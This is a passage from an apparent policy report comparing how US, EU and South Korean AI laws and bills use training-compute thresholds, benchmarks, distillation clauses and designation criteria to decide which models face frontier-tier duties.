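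By early July the clause was gone, and the bill covered only models that had taken more than 10^26 operations and had also cost more than $100 million to train, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* attributes the bill's repeated amendments to pushback from stakeholders who said that it would stifle innovation. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, blamed the change on industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill. This is one side's account, but the clause was easy to criticize because small companies could not be sure from its wording that they were exempt.

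The final text also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute thresholds but not the cost thresholds. The governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the bill.

A federal version of the May clause would also require someone to announce each year how much compute now equals 10^26 operations in 2024. Until 2024, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Unless Congress had expressly told an agency to publish the updated figure, a developer who challenged it would have a better chance of winning than before that ruling.

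### A place among the best

A law can also compare a model with its contemporaries, as the Center's 2024 bill did with the phrase "at or very near the frontier". South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has a similar condition for what it calls high-performance AI. *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, by Eichen, describes this as a system that represents state-of-the-art technology, while the *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, describes it as one that "applies cutting-edge AI technology". The two English versions could lead to different results. Ferret could meet the second, because its developer might well have used the latest distillation methods. It might not meet the first, because it is close to the best models on software flaws but not overall.

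A standard of this kind never needs updating, because the frontier moves as new models are released. But a developer has to know how rival models perform, and a rival's release can immediately take a model out of the higher tier even though the model is no less dangerous than before. If Ferret can find flaws in a hospital's software in 2026, it can still find them in 2028, when better models exist, unless the hospital has fixed them.

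*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses a variant that avoids this problem by basing the tier on how well regulators understand a model. American chemicals law works in roughly this way. The Environmental Protection Agency lists the substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance not on the list is "new" and needs permission. Under a similar AI law, Ferret would start in the higher tier and leave it once the regulator had examined the model and was satisfied that it understood the risks. The regulator would need a procedure for deciding when it knew enough, and would have to examine a great many models.

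### Descent from a covered model

Showing that one model was derived from another is easier than showing what a model can do. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), to give its full title, also covered any model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to one of those, if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. It required large developers to publish a safety protocol before deploying a covered model, keep records of their tests and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

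Ferret looks like the kind of model the clause was meant to cover, but its developer could avoid the clause in several ways. The clause applied only if training cost more than $5 million. Foley & Lardner estimated the cost of 10^26 operations at about $100 million in 2024, which would put Ferret's training at about $5 million. At Heim and Koessler's rates, it would be $3.5 million. Cheaper cloud computing would lower the figure further, so the same model could be covered one year and not the next. The bill also counted only the final training run, and a developer might argue that recording the teacher's answers beforehand was not part of it.

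The definition of distillation required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger one, but Ferret comes close to its teacher only at finding software flaws. A court might consider that enough because the law addresses serious harm, or it might require the models to be similar overall. The definition also covered only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples of correct output, so it might exclude reinforcement learning in which the teacher judges the smaller model's output.

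The last and most important gap is that the duties applied only to a "large developer", one that had trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The company that built the teacher would qualify if it also built Ferret. A rival that had copied the teacher's abilities through its public interface would need to train about twenty models like Ferret before the duties applied to it, even if each counted as a frontier model. The rival might not know whether its teacher was a covered model, because companies seldom publish what their training runs cost.

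The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how a determined party can exploit a definition like this. It banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit", so the Soviet Union developed missiles that would travel part of the way round the Earth but come down before completing an orbit. The two governments agreed on better wording only in 1979, and distillation techniques change much faster than missile technology.

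According to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, New York's amendments of March 2026 removed both the coverage of distilled models and the $100 million floor, and substituted California's definition, which is based on compute alone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) finds the scope of the two states' laws identical, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's. The distillation clause therefore seems to have been removed to make the two laws uniform, not because anyone had shown it to be unworkable, though Ferret suggests that it would have needed repair.

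### A list of factors

A legislature can also list several proxies and let an authority weigh them. Annex XIII of the EU's AI Act lists seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The European Commission considers these criteria when it decides whether a model belongs in the higher tier.

With this form, a developer can gather all the relevant facts and still not know which tier its model belongs in. Ferret's size and general scores count against moving it to the higher tier, while its skill with software flaws counts in favour, and the list does not set how much each factor counts. The developer has to predict how officials will weigh the factors, or ask them. But manipulating any one number would gain a developer little, and a list that mixes inputs, abilities and use is unlikely to become useless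 all at once.

### "Or", "and" and presumptions

The effect of a capability criterion also depends on the word that joins it to the compute threshold. With "or", a model that meets either one is placed in the higher tier, so the criterion is a capability override. With "and", a model has to meet both, so the criterion can exempt high-compute models but can't add low-compute ones. A law can also create a rebuttable presumption by treating high compute as evidence of capability and allowing the developer to show that the model lacks that capability.

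| Model | Compute or capability | Compute and capability | Capability, presumed from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| High compute, dangerous | Higher tier | Higher tier | Higher tier |
| High compute, harmless | Higher tier | Lower tier | Higher tier unless the developer disproves the presumption |
| Low compute, dangerous | Higher tier | Lower tier | Higher tier if someone establishes the capability |
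| Low compute, harmless | Lower tier | Lower tier | Lower tier |

Eichen and Shin & Kim report that South Korea's safety duties for high-performance AI apply only to a system that meets all three of these conditions: at least 10^26 FLOP of cumulative training compute, state-of-the-art technology, and the potential for widespread and significant effects on people, including on their fundamental rights. Shin & Kim cite Article 32 of the act and Article 24 of the presidential decree that fills in its details. Ferret fails the first condition, so the duties do not apply to it, whatever its abilities.

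The conditions are so strict that, when the law took effect, the Korean government believed no model anywhere met them, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). The compute threshold came from an American national security memorandum, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*. *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, objected that very few models would qualify because the threshold is ten times the European one. That objection concerned only the threshold, and the two extra conditions can only reduce the number of qualifying models further.

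The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill introduced in the US Congress, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if they were also broadly capable or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cyber operations. This would have exempted a very large weather model, which a capability criterion cannot do if it only adds models to those above a compute threshold. But the bill would also have excluded a small model built for designing toxins, even though biology and chemistry were among the listed fields.

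The change to SB 1047 therefore did more than replace one criterion with another. It also changed the error that the law guarded against, from covering too little in the May text to covering too much in the final text. A fixed compute threshold tends towards both errors over time, but neither text guarded against both.

In principle, a presumption handles both problems better. In the EU's version, the legal test is whether a model has high-impact capabilities, and training compute above 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption that it does. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold can rebut the presumption, and an authority can designate a dangerous model below it. Ferret, trained with half that much compute, faces no presumption, so someone else has to notice what it can do.

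### Choosing between the forms

| Form | Advance notice to developers | Ease of evasion | Ageing | Use before training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Good, once the list is public | Easy, by weak testing | Fast | By testing unfinished versions |
| Described harm | Poor | Hard | Slow | Only if the wording covers plans or forecasts |
| Reference model | Fair | Moderate | Covers more models every year | Yes, by forecast |
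| Place among the best | Poor, since it depends on rivals | Moderate, by waiting for a rival's release | Slow, but releases models that are still dangerous | By an uncertain forecast |
| Descent | Good, if the teacher's history is known | Easy, by changing the technique | Fast | Yes |
| List of factors | Poor | Hard | Slow | Rarely |

The forms that give developers the clearest notice are also the easiest to evade, because a company that knows exactly where the line is can stop just short of it. A criterion can apply during training only if it is based on something other than the finished model's abilities, such as its teacher model, or on a forecast of those abilities. Whether it applies that early depends on small differences in wording. A clause that covers only what a model "has demonstrated" applies too late, whereas SB 1047 used the performance a developer could "reasonably" expect,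 and Executive Order 14110 applied to companies that showed an intent to develop a dual-use model.

Regdularly updating a criterion helps keep it from becoming outdated, but only up to a point. In 1991 the United States restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept overtaking the limit, and the Clinton administration raised it six times between 1994 and 2000, to 85,000 million. By then buyers could link cheap unrestricted machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so limiting individual machines did little to restrict access to computing power. The government kept using the measure until 2006. A statute that lets an agency raise a benchmark's pass mark but not replace the benchmark would create the same problem once every model scores near 100%.

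An agency's new capability test could also be out of date before it took effect. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer them, which takes several months to several years, and in Barry's comparison, open models were only six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber capabilities. Agencies can skip some rulemaking steps for good cause, and the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait when it tightened its controls on AI chips in October 2023.

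*The Governance Misspecification Problem* recommends regular reviews, quick updates and a statement of purpose in the law, though it concedes that agencies often treat reviews as a formality. If the RAISE Act had stated that its distillation clause was meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading to cheaper models, a court would have had good reason to find Ferret similar enough on the basis of one dangerous ability.

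The forms also work better in combination. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests that a general description of capabilities suits a statute, while specific measures suit regulations, which an agency can change more easily. A legislature could therefore describe the harm, as Executive Order 14110 did, and expressly authorise an agency to choose, replace and score the tests that show when a model can cause it. Ferret's developer could then look up the current test for finding software flaws and the result that would move the model up. If the agency had not yet listed such a test, the description could still apply, as long as the statute made the listed tests sufficient but not necessary for the higher tier.

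## How can the EU place a model in its upper class below the compute line?

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed capability override now in force. Its upper class is "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in this class, but the European Commission can add a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or market reach.

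### Compute as evidence of capability

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the law as it stood on July 27, 2026, a model belongs in the upper class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. The Commission's *Recital 111* page, which gives part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that equal or surpass the abilities of "the most advanced" general-purpose models. It also describes training compute as only one of the relevant approximations for capability.

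Read literally, this automatically puts a small model that is as capable as the best ones in the upper class. The rule has little practical effect, however, because the Commission does not expect anyone to report such a model. Article 52 requires a provider (roughly, the company that puts a model on the market) to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities. But the Commission's guidelines for providers, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) dates to July 18, 2025, list only two triggers for notification until the Commission adds others. The model must cross 10^25 FLOP, or the provider must have heavily modified a model that already had high-impact capabilities. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, which summarises the guidelines, describes them as not legally binding,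 so a court could take a stricter view of a provider that knew its small model matched the best.

According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that further trains someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original is in the upper class and the company can't find out how much compute it took, the cutoff is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. A company can therefore enter the upper class even if its own training run was well below the 10^25 threshold.

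Only a general-purpose model can be in the upper class. The guidelines' first indication that a model is general-purpose is that it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. They allow exceptions in both directions. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP but can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose. *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* proposes measuring generality directly, with tests in four areas of cognition. By any of these standards, a narrow tool like MegaSyn, the drug-discovery program that designed toxic molecules, would not be general-purpose. The Commission therefore could not designate it, however dangerous it was, although it can designate general-purpose models trained with little compute.

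### Seven criteria and one number

Annex XIII lists what the Commission must take into account when it considers a designation. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces the text, which comes down to this:

| Criterion | What it concerns |
|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | Input |
| (b) Quality or size of the training data | Input |
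| (c) Training compute, or the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training | Input |
| (d) Types of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences, and the state of the art for each | Partly design, partly capability |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and its tools | Capability |
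| (f) Impact on the EU's internal market through reach | Market reach |
| (g) Number of registered end-users | Market reach |

Only criterion (e) directly concerns what a model can do. The annex's only number is in (f), where the Act presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The presumption applies only to that criterion, so reaching 10,000 business users does not automatically put a model in the upper class.

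Criteria (f) and (g) make the clause wider than a capability override. Recital 111 treats significant reach as an alternative to high capability, which suggests that the Commission could designate a mediocre model that thousands of companies had built into their products. But artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* quotes the definition of systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models, so the provider of a merely popular model could argue that the model poses none. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a proposal, in a study published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre, to make the number of people using a model a key indicator.

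### From notification to reassessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate their compute before the main training run begins, so a provider planning to exceed 10^25 FLOP must notify the Commission before it has a model to test. The provider reports its estimate to two significant digits and explains how it calculated the figure.

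The provider can use the notification to argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. The evidence can include benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training has not finished. The guidelines put the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. As under Executive Order 14110, safeguards don't help the provider's case, and reducing the risk is one of the duties that come with the upper class. Those duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If it accepts them, the model leaves the upper class when the provider learns of the decision. The provider must notify again if the model changes substantially.

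This right of rebuttal means the EU can also exclude a model above the compute threshold from its upper class. The right should matter more each year, because the guidelines treat "the most advanced models" as a moving standard while the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it. As models that are not among the most advanced cross the threshold, their providers should have a good case for exclusion.

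The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative, or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. Article 90, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 90* page, lets the panel send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons and the provider's point of contact. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert needs a simple majority. If at least a third of the members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a provider, though the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may refuse.

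The cross-references between the articles are slightly inconsistent. Article 52(4), which gives the Commission its power to designate, mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. It omits alerts that a model meets the conditions of Article 51, though these seem the more natural ground for moving a model up. The omission probably makes no difference, since Article 51 does not distinguish between the two kinds of alert and the Commission can designate a model without any alert.

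After an alert, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself before deciding whether to designate it. A provider whose model is designated can request a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and must give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission maintains the designation, the provider must wait at least another six months before asking again. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the upper class, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

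### Measuring distance from the frontier

The Act does not explain how to tell whether a model matches the most advanced ones, and the guidelines do not set a qualifying score. When a provider contests the presumption, the Commission will consider the model's benchmark results, how far its compute exceeds the threshold, and anything else that affects its abilities.

In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced six outside studies, published by its Joint Research Centre, on how to assess these models. One of them, *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), offers a formula. The formula does not represent the Commission's position, and the study leaves open whether it is suitable for legal classification.

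The researchers ran 33 models on four benchmarks. These were MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers to each question; GPQA Diamond; the most difficult level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems; and HumanEval, which consists of programming tasks. They put the results on a common scale and applied principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. That sum accounted for 69% of the variation, and the researchers interpret it as general capability. With each score written as a fraction between 0 and 1,

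capability = 3.27 × GPQA Diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 1.98 × HumanEval + 2.30 × MATH level 5 − 5.25.

The regulator then chooses a reference model it considers just capable enough for the upper class, and that model's result becomes the threshold. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.99. To avoid testing weak models in full, the regulator would start with MMLU-Pro and stop testing any model that scored below 65%. The remaining models would then need at least 40% on GPQA Diamond and 45% on MATH level 5. Only models that passed both stages would take the rest of the tests. The researchers would add two tests to that final set, to measure how well a model works as an agent on software and machine-learning tasks. The percentages are illustrative.

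The ranking does not depend much on any one benchmark. Removing one benchmark at a time produced rankings that matched the original with a Kendall's tau of 0.91 to 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. Removing two at a time gave 0.80 to 0.88. Running the tests improperly can distort the ranking, though. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest open models of early 2025, came 31st of 33 because it kept running out of tokens before giving an answer. Its MMLU-Pro score of 49.9% would have released it at the first stage.

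Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the benchmarks and the threshold every six months, and retiring a benchmark once the three best models score within a percentage point of its maximum. They thought HumanEval might already have stopped distinguishing the best models by May 2025.

Even a good measure of general ability would not measure danger. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks with the capabilities and tendencies that concern EU regulators, and argue that these benchmarks were not designed to measure systemic risk. The invented model Ferret would get an average score on the formula, but the Commission could still consider its skill at finding software flaws under criterion (e), which covers evaluations of any kind.

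### Annex XIII applied to DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a real model that the criteria might have caught. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and the company trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. It is also one of the 33 models in the study. Suppose that the Commission had assessed it in February 2025. (In fact the duties began that August, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.)

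The input criteria give mixed support for designating DeepSeek-V3. It has more total parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, which is above the compute threshold, but far fewer active ones, and the annex does not specify whether to count total or active parameters. Its training set was large, though not unusually so for a leading model. Its compute counts against designation. Recital 111 would include any computation used to generate synthetic training data, which the rule of thumb leaves out, but this addition would have to triple the total to reach 10^25 FLOP. The model handles only text, so criterion (d) adds little to the case for designation.

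The case for designation rests on criterion (e). DeepSeek-V3 scored 76.3% on MMLU-Pro, 55.1% on GPQA Diamond, 66.2% on MATH level 5 and 88.4% on HumanEval, which clears all the suggested minimums. The formula gives it a score of 1.81, or 1.83 before the weights are rounded. That is well above GPT-4o and slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 1.78. Llama 3.1 405B took more than three times as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but scored only 0.52. On this evidence, the compute threshold would have put both DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B in the wrong class.

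The reach criteria suit companies that sell access to a model through accounts. DeepSeek can count the registered users of its own service, but anyone can download the weights and run them without registering. The annex's criteria will therefore probably underestimate the reach of most open-weight models.

The Commission could have justified designating DeepSeek-V3 only by giving criterion (e) the most weight. It had good reason to do so, because (e) bears most directly on the legal question of whether a model's abilities equal those of the most advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 came fifth of 33. But three of the four models above it were OpenAI's new reasoning models, and the Commission could also have defended a refusal by taking those as the standard.

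The choice of reference model would therefore have decided the outcome. By July 2025, Hobbhahn and colleagues thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference than GPT-4o. An early version of o1 scored 2.79 on the formula, almost a point above DeepSeek-V3. By December 2026, DeepSeek-V3 is so far behind the frontier that the Commission could hardly find it has high-impact capabilities. If the Commission had designated it in 2025, DeepSeek could now request a reassessment, citing the newer models as its new reason, although its own model would be no less able to do harm than before.

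GLM-5.3, which may also be below the threshold, is a more pressing case. If the Commission required a model to match the current leaders, an open model that was always six months behind them, as GLM-5.3 was on cyber capabilities, could never enter the upper class, however dangerous it became. Article 51 gives the Commission some discretion, because a designation requires only "equivalent" capabilities or impact.

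Designation also changes more for an open model than for a closed one. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's transparency duties unless they pose a systemic risk. The developer of a designated open model would lose that exemption and take on the duties of the upper class, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them as before.

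### No known designation by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reliable public report of the Commission designating a model below the threshold, the panel issuing an alert, or a provider successfully rebutting the presumption. A rebuttal could have succeeded in private, since providers submit their documents confidentially and Article 52 does not require the Commission to announce when it accepts one. A designation should be easier to notice because of the public list.

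The law has not changed either. The Digital Omnibus, listed as Regulation 2026/1744 in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, mainly postponed and adjusted the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category based on how people use AI. The Commission's online text, which marks the Omnibus's amendments, shows none in Articles 51 and 52. The Commission also does not appear to have adopted a delegated act, the type of secondary legislation it could use to change the threshold, add benchmarks or update Annex XIII.

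The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on June 1, 2026, ten months after the duties began, and gained its enforcement powers only on August 2. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff. According to official guidance described in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fall short.

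The Commission's best-known inquiries concern companies whose leading models are almost certainly above the threshold. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to check compute figures and evaluation results itself. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) similarly objects that providers' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" means. The Commission has even less information about a model below the threshold, because the provider does not have to declare anything.

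### Criteria without weights

Annex XIII sets no weights or cut-offs for designation, so two officials could reach different decisions about the same model, and a provider would struggle to show that either was wrong. According to CADE, companies have complained more generally that the Act's distinctions about capability and systemic risk are hard to interpret in practice.

Defenders of the annex can reply that discretion lets the annex cover cases nobody foresaw. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment" and acknowledges that a model's full range of abilities may become clearer only after its release. The EU published the Act in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. A formula fixed then would probably have relied on parameters, data and training compute, and would have missed much of what those models gained from computation during use. Criterion (e)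 covers those models' abilities regardless of the source.

That is a good argument for keeping the list open, but the Commission could still give developers more guidance. A delegated act could require providers to notify the Commission when a model reaches a set benchmark score, and the Commission could still weigh the other criteria and designate models that score lower. The score would then pick out models for a closer look, which is the role Heim and Koessler give to compute. It would also fill the gap in the notification rules, since providers would have to report small models that reached the score. At present the Commission has to find such models itself, or rely on the panel or other outsiders to notice them.

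## Why do most US frontier AI statutes and bills keep to compute?

No US frontier AI statute lets an authority designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, as the European Commission can. The statutes enacted in California, New York and Illinois determine coverage by training compute and company size, as does the main federal bill of 2026. Under all four, a model's abilities matter only after it crosses the threshold, when its developer has to assess them.

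### Three states with one definition

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the nearly final text, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company that trains one is a "frontier developer", and it is also a "large frontier developer" if it had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

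Under SB 53, every frontier developer must report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new model, covering details such as its languages and intended uses. A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company may set these thresholds in several tiers. SB 53 therefore allows for capability tiers, but the developer defines them, and they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Gluck points out in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law explicitly requires a specific test.

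The definition of catastrophic risk also covers only frontier models, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations cannot pose a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, whatever it can do. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models, but does not require them to.

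New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, with the amendments that removed its coverage of distilled models. Gluck reads the amended act as having the same scope as California's SB 53, except that the model must have some connection with New York and universities doing academic research are exempt. The act also lets the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, a power SB 53 does not give any California agency for this purpose. But a rule that covered smaller models because of their abilities would contradict the act's own definition, and a developer would probably succeed in challenging it.

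Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, with a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The version the state Senate passed, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's definitions almost word for word, including the $500 million figure. Its auditors check whether a large developer has complied with the act's framework and disclosure rules, a task that would not lead them to a dangerous model below the compute threshold. From 2029, the state's emergency management agency must report every year and can use the report to recommend changes to the act.

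These laws cover few models and developers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of frontier AI laws up to June 2026, counts three models above 10^26 in Epoch AI's data (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. It concludes that in practice SB 53 would cover only xAI and OpenAI. The true number of companies is probably higher, since Epoch AI can count only the models whose compute it can estimate. Anthropic, for example, expected to be covered and told California's legislators that SB 53 would govern "frontier AI developers like Anthropic".

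The texts look alike partly because their drafters copied one another. CSIS finds that the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on several of the bills. The states also want uniformity. Capitol News Illinois reports that the Illinois law, modelled on the other two, furthers a push for a state-led national framework, and that Governor JB Pritzker blamed Congress for failing to pass something similar. A state that added its own capability test would depart from the common definition and give companies a new reason to complain about a patchwork of state laws.

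### What California cut from SB 53

California had good reason to consider criteria other than compute. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he objected partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. The expert group he then appointed advised legislators to make sure they could replace the metrics as well as adjust the threshold values, and cited the EU's Annex XIII and scientific panel as examples.

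SB 53 at first covered some models below its compute threshold. In its analysis of the July 2025 version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a "large developer" as anyone who had trained at least one model with more than 10^26 operations. The duties applied to that developer's foundation models generally, including those below the threshold. A developer could leave a model out of its safety protocol if the model posed no material catastrophic risk, but it had to explain how it made such exclusions. Ferret, for example, is the invented model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP and is very good at finding software flaws. If the company that trained Ferret's much larger teacher had also built Ferret, it would have had to include Ferret in its protocol or explain leaving it out, while a company that had trained only small models would have had no such duty.

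The July version also required the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer every year from 2027. The committee thought a new definition might use capability thresholds. But the bill set three aims for any new definition: developers should be able to tell early, ideally before training, whether it covered them; the test should be simple; and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. All three aims are hard to meet with a capability criterion, while a compute threshold meets at least the first two well.

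The bill also limited what the attorney general could do about poorer developers, or developers well behind the frontier. If the attorney general found that they might create substantial catastrophic risk, the bill required the attorney general to report this to the legislature and propose a way to deal with it. The attorney general could not regulate those developers until the legislature passed another law. CSIS likens this to the EU's designation power, but calls it less flexible. The similarity is slight, because the attorney general could only have asked the legislature for a power that the Commission already has.

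The committee's September analysis lists the removal of both provisions among the changes made "to address opposition concerns", along with raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping mandatory audits. In place of the attorney general's rulemaking, the Department of Technology must advise the legislature each year on whether to update the definitions, with its first report due by January 1, 2027. The department may suggest criteria based on capabilities, but the legislature does not have to act on its advice.

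The analysis does not link each cut to a particular opponent, and not all of the opponents' published arguments support a narrower law. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that the bill should "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek as proof that a small company can build a powerful and risky model, and quoted the governor's experts, who had warned against thresholds based on general facts about a company. Their argument would also support a capability criterion, though they made it to attack the revenue test, and they speak for large companies that would gain if smaller competitors had the same duties. In the same letter, they asked for lighter penalties and less disclosure.

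The committee justified the revenue test as a way to spare start-ups. The governor's experts had concluded that compute works best, if at all, as a simple first filter for finding developers who deserve more scrutiny. SB 53's author responded by adding revenue as a second filter, which reduced the number of developers covered. That helps a start-up whose large model is harmless, but it does nothing about dangerous models trained with less compute, and it exempts some dangerous models trained with more. Anthropic defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. This was a fair generalisation in 2025, but it is harder to defend after GLM-5.3, which shows how soon developers with less compute can follow the leaders.

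Newsom thus signed a law with much the same weakness he had criticised a year earlier. But the two bills imposed very different duties on developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down and forbidden them to release models that posed an unreasonable risk, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish what they do. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Legislators may reasonably accept a cruder test of who is covered when the duty is mainly to publish documents. The public still loses information, because nobody has to publish a risk assessment for the models the test misses.

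### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9925, the successor to a draft called the Great American AI Act. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and divides their developers into three classes by financial criteria. Congress does not appear to have enacted it by early December 2026.

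| Class | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish and follow a safety framework, register, and hire a yearly auditor |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also submit to continuing assessment by a federally licensed verifier |

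These tiers rank companies instead of models. A very large developer's least capable frontier model brings more oversight than a start-up's most dangerous one.

Section 3(f) lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security change the compute threshold, but only to "increase" it. The Under Secretary must aim for a level that covers only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and must take account of advances in algorithmic efficiency. This second requirement conflicts with the increase-only rule, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If efficiency doubles every nine months, an ability that once took 10^26 operations would take about 1.6 × 10^25 by the first compulsory review, two years on. The Under Secretary could publish that finding but could not lower the threshold in response.

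The rule makes sense as protection for developers. Raising the threshold as training runs grow exempts ordinary models, and companies below it can be sure that no official will extend coverage to them without a vote of Congress. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill did the opposite, making it much easier to tighten a definition than to loosen one.

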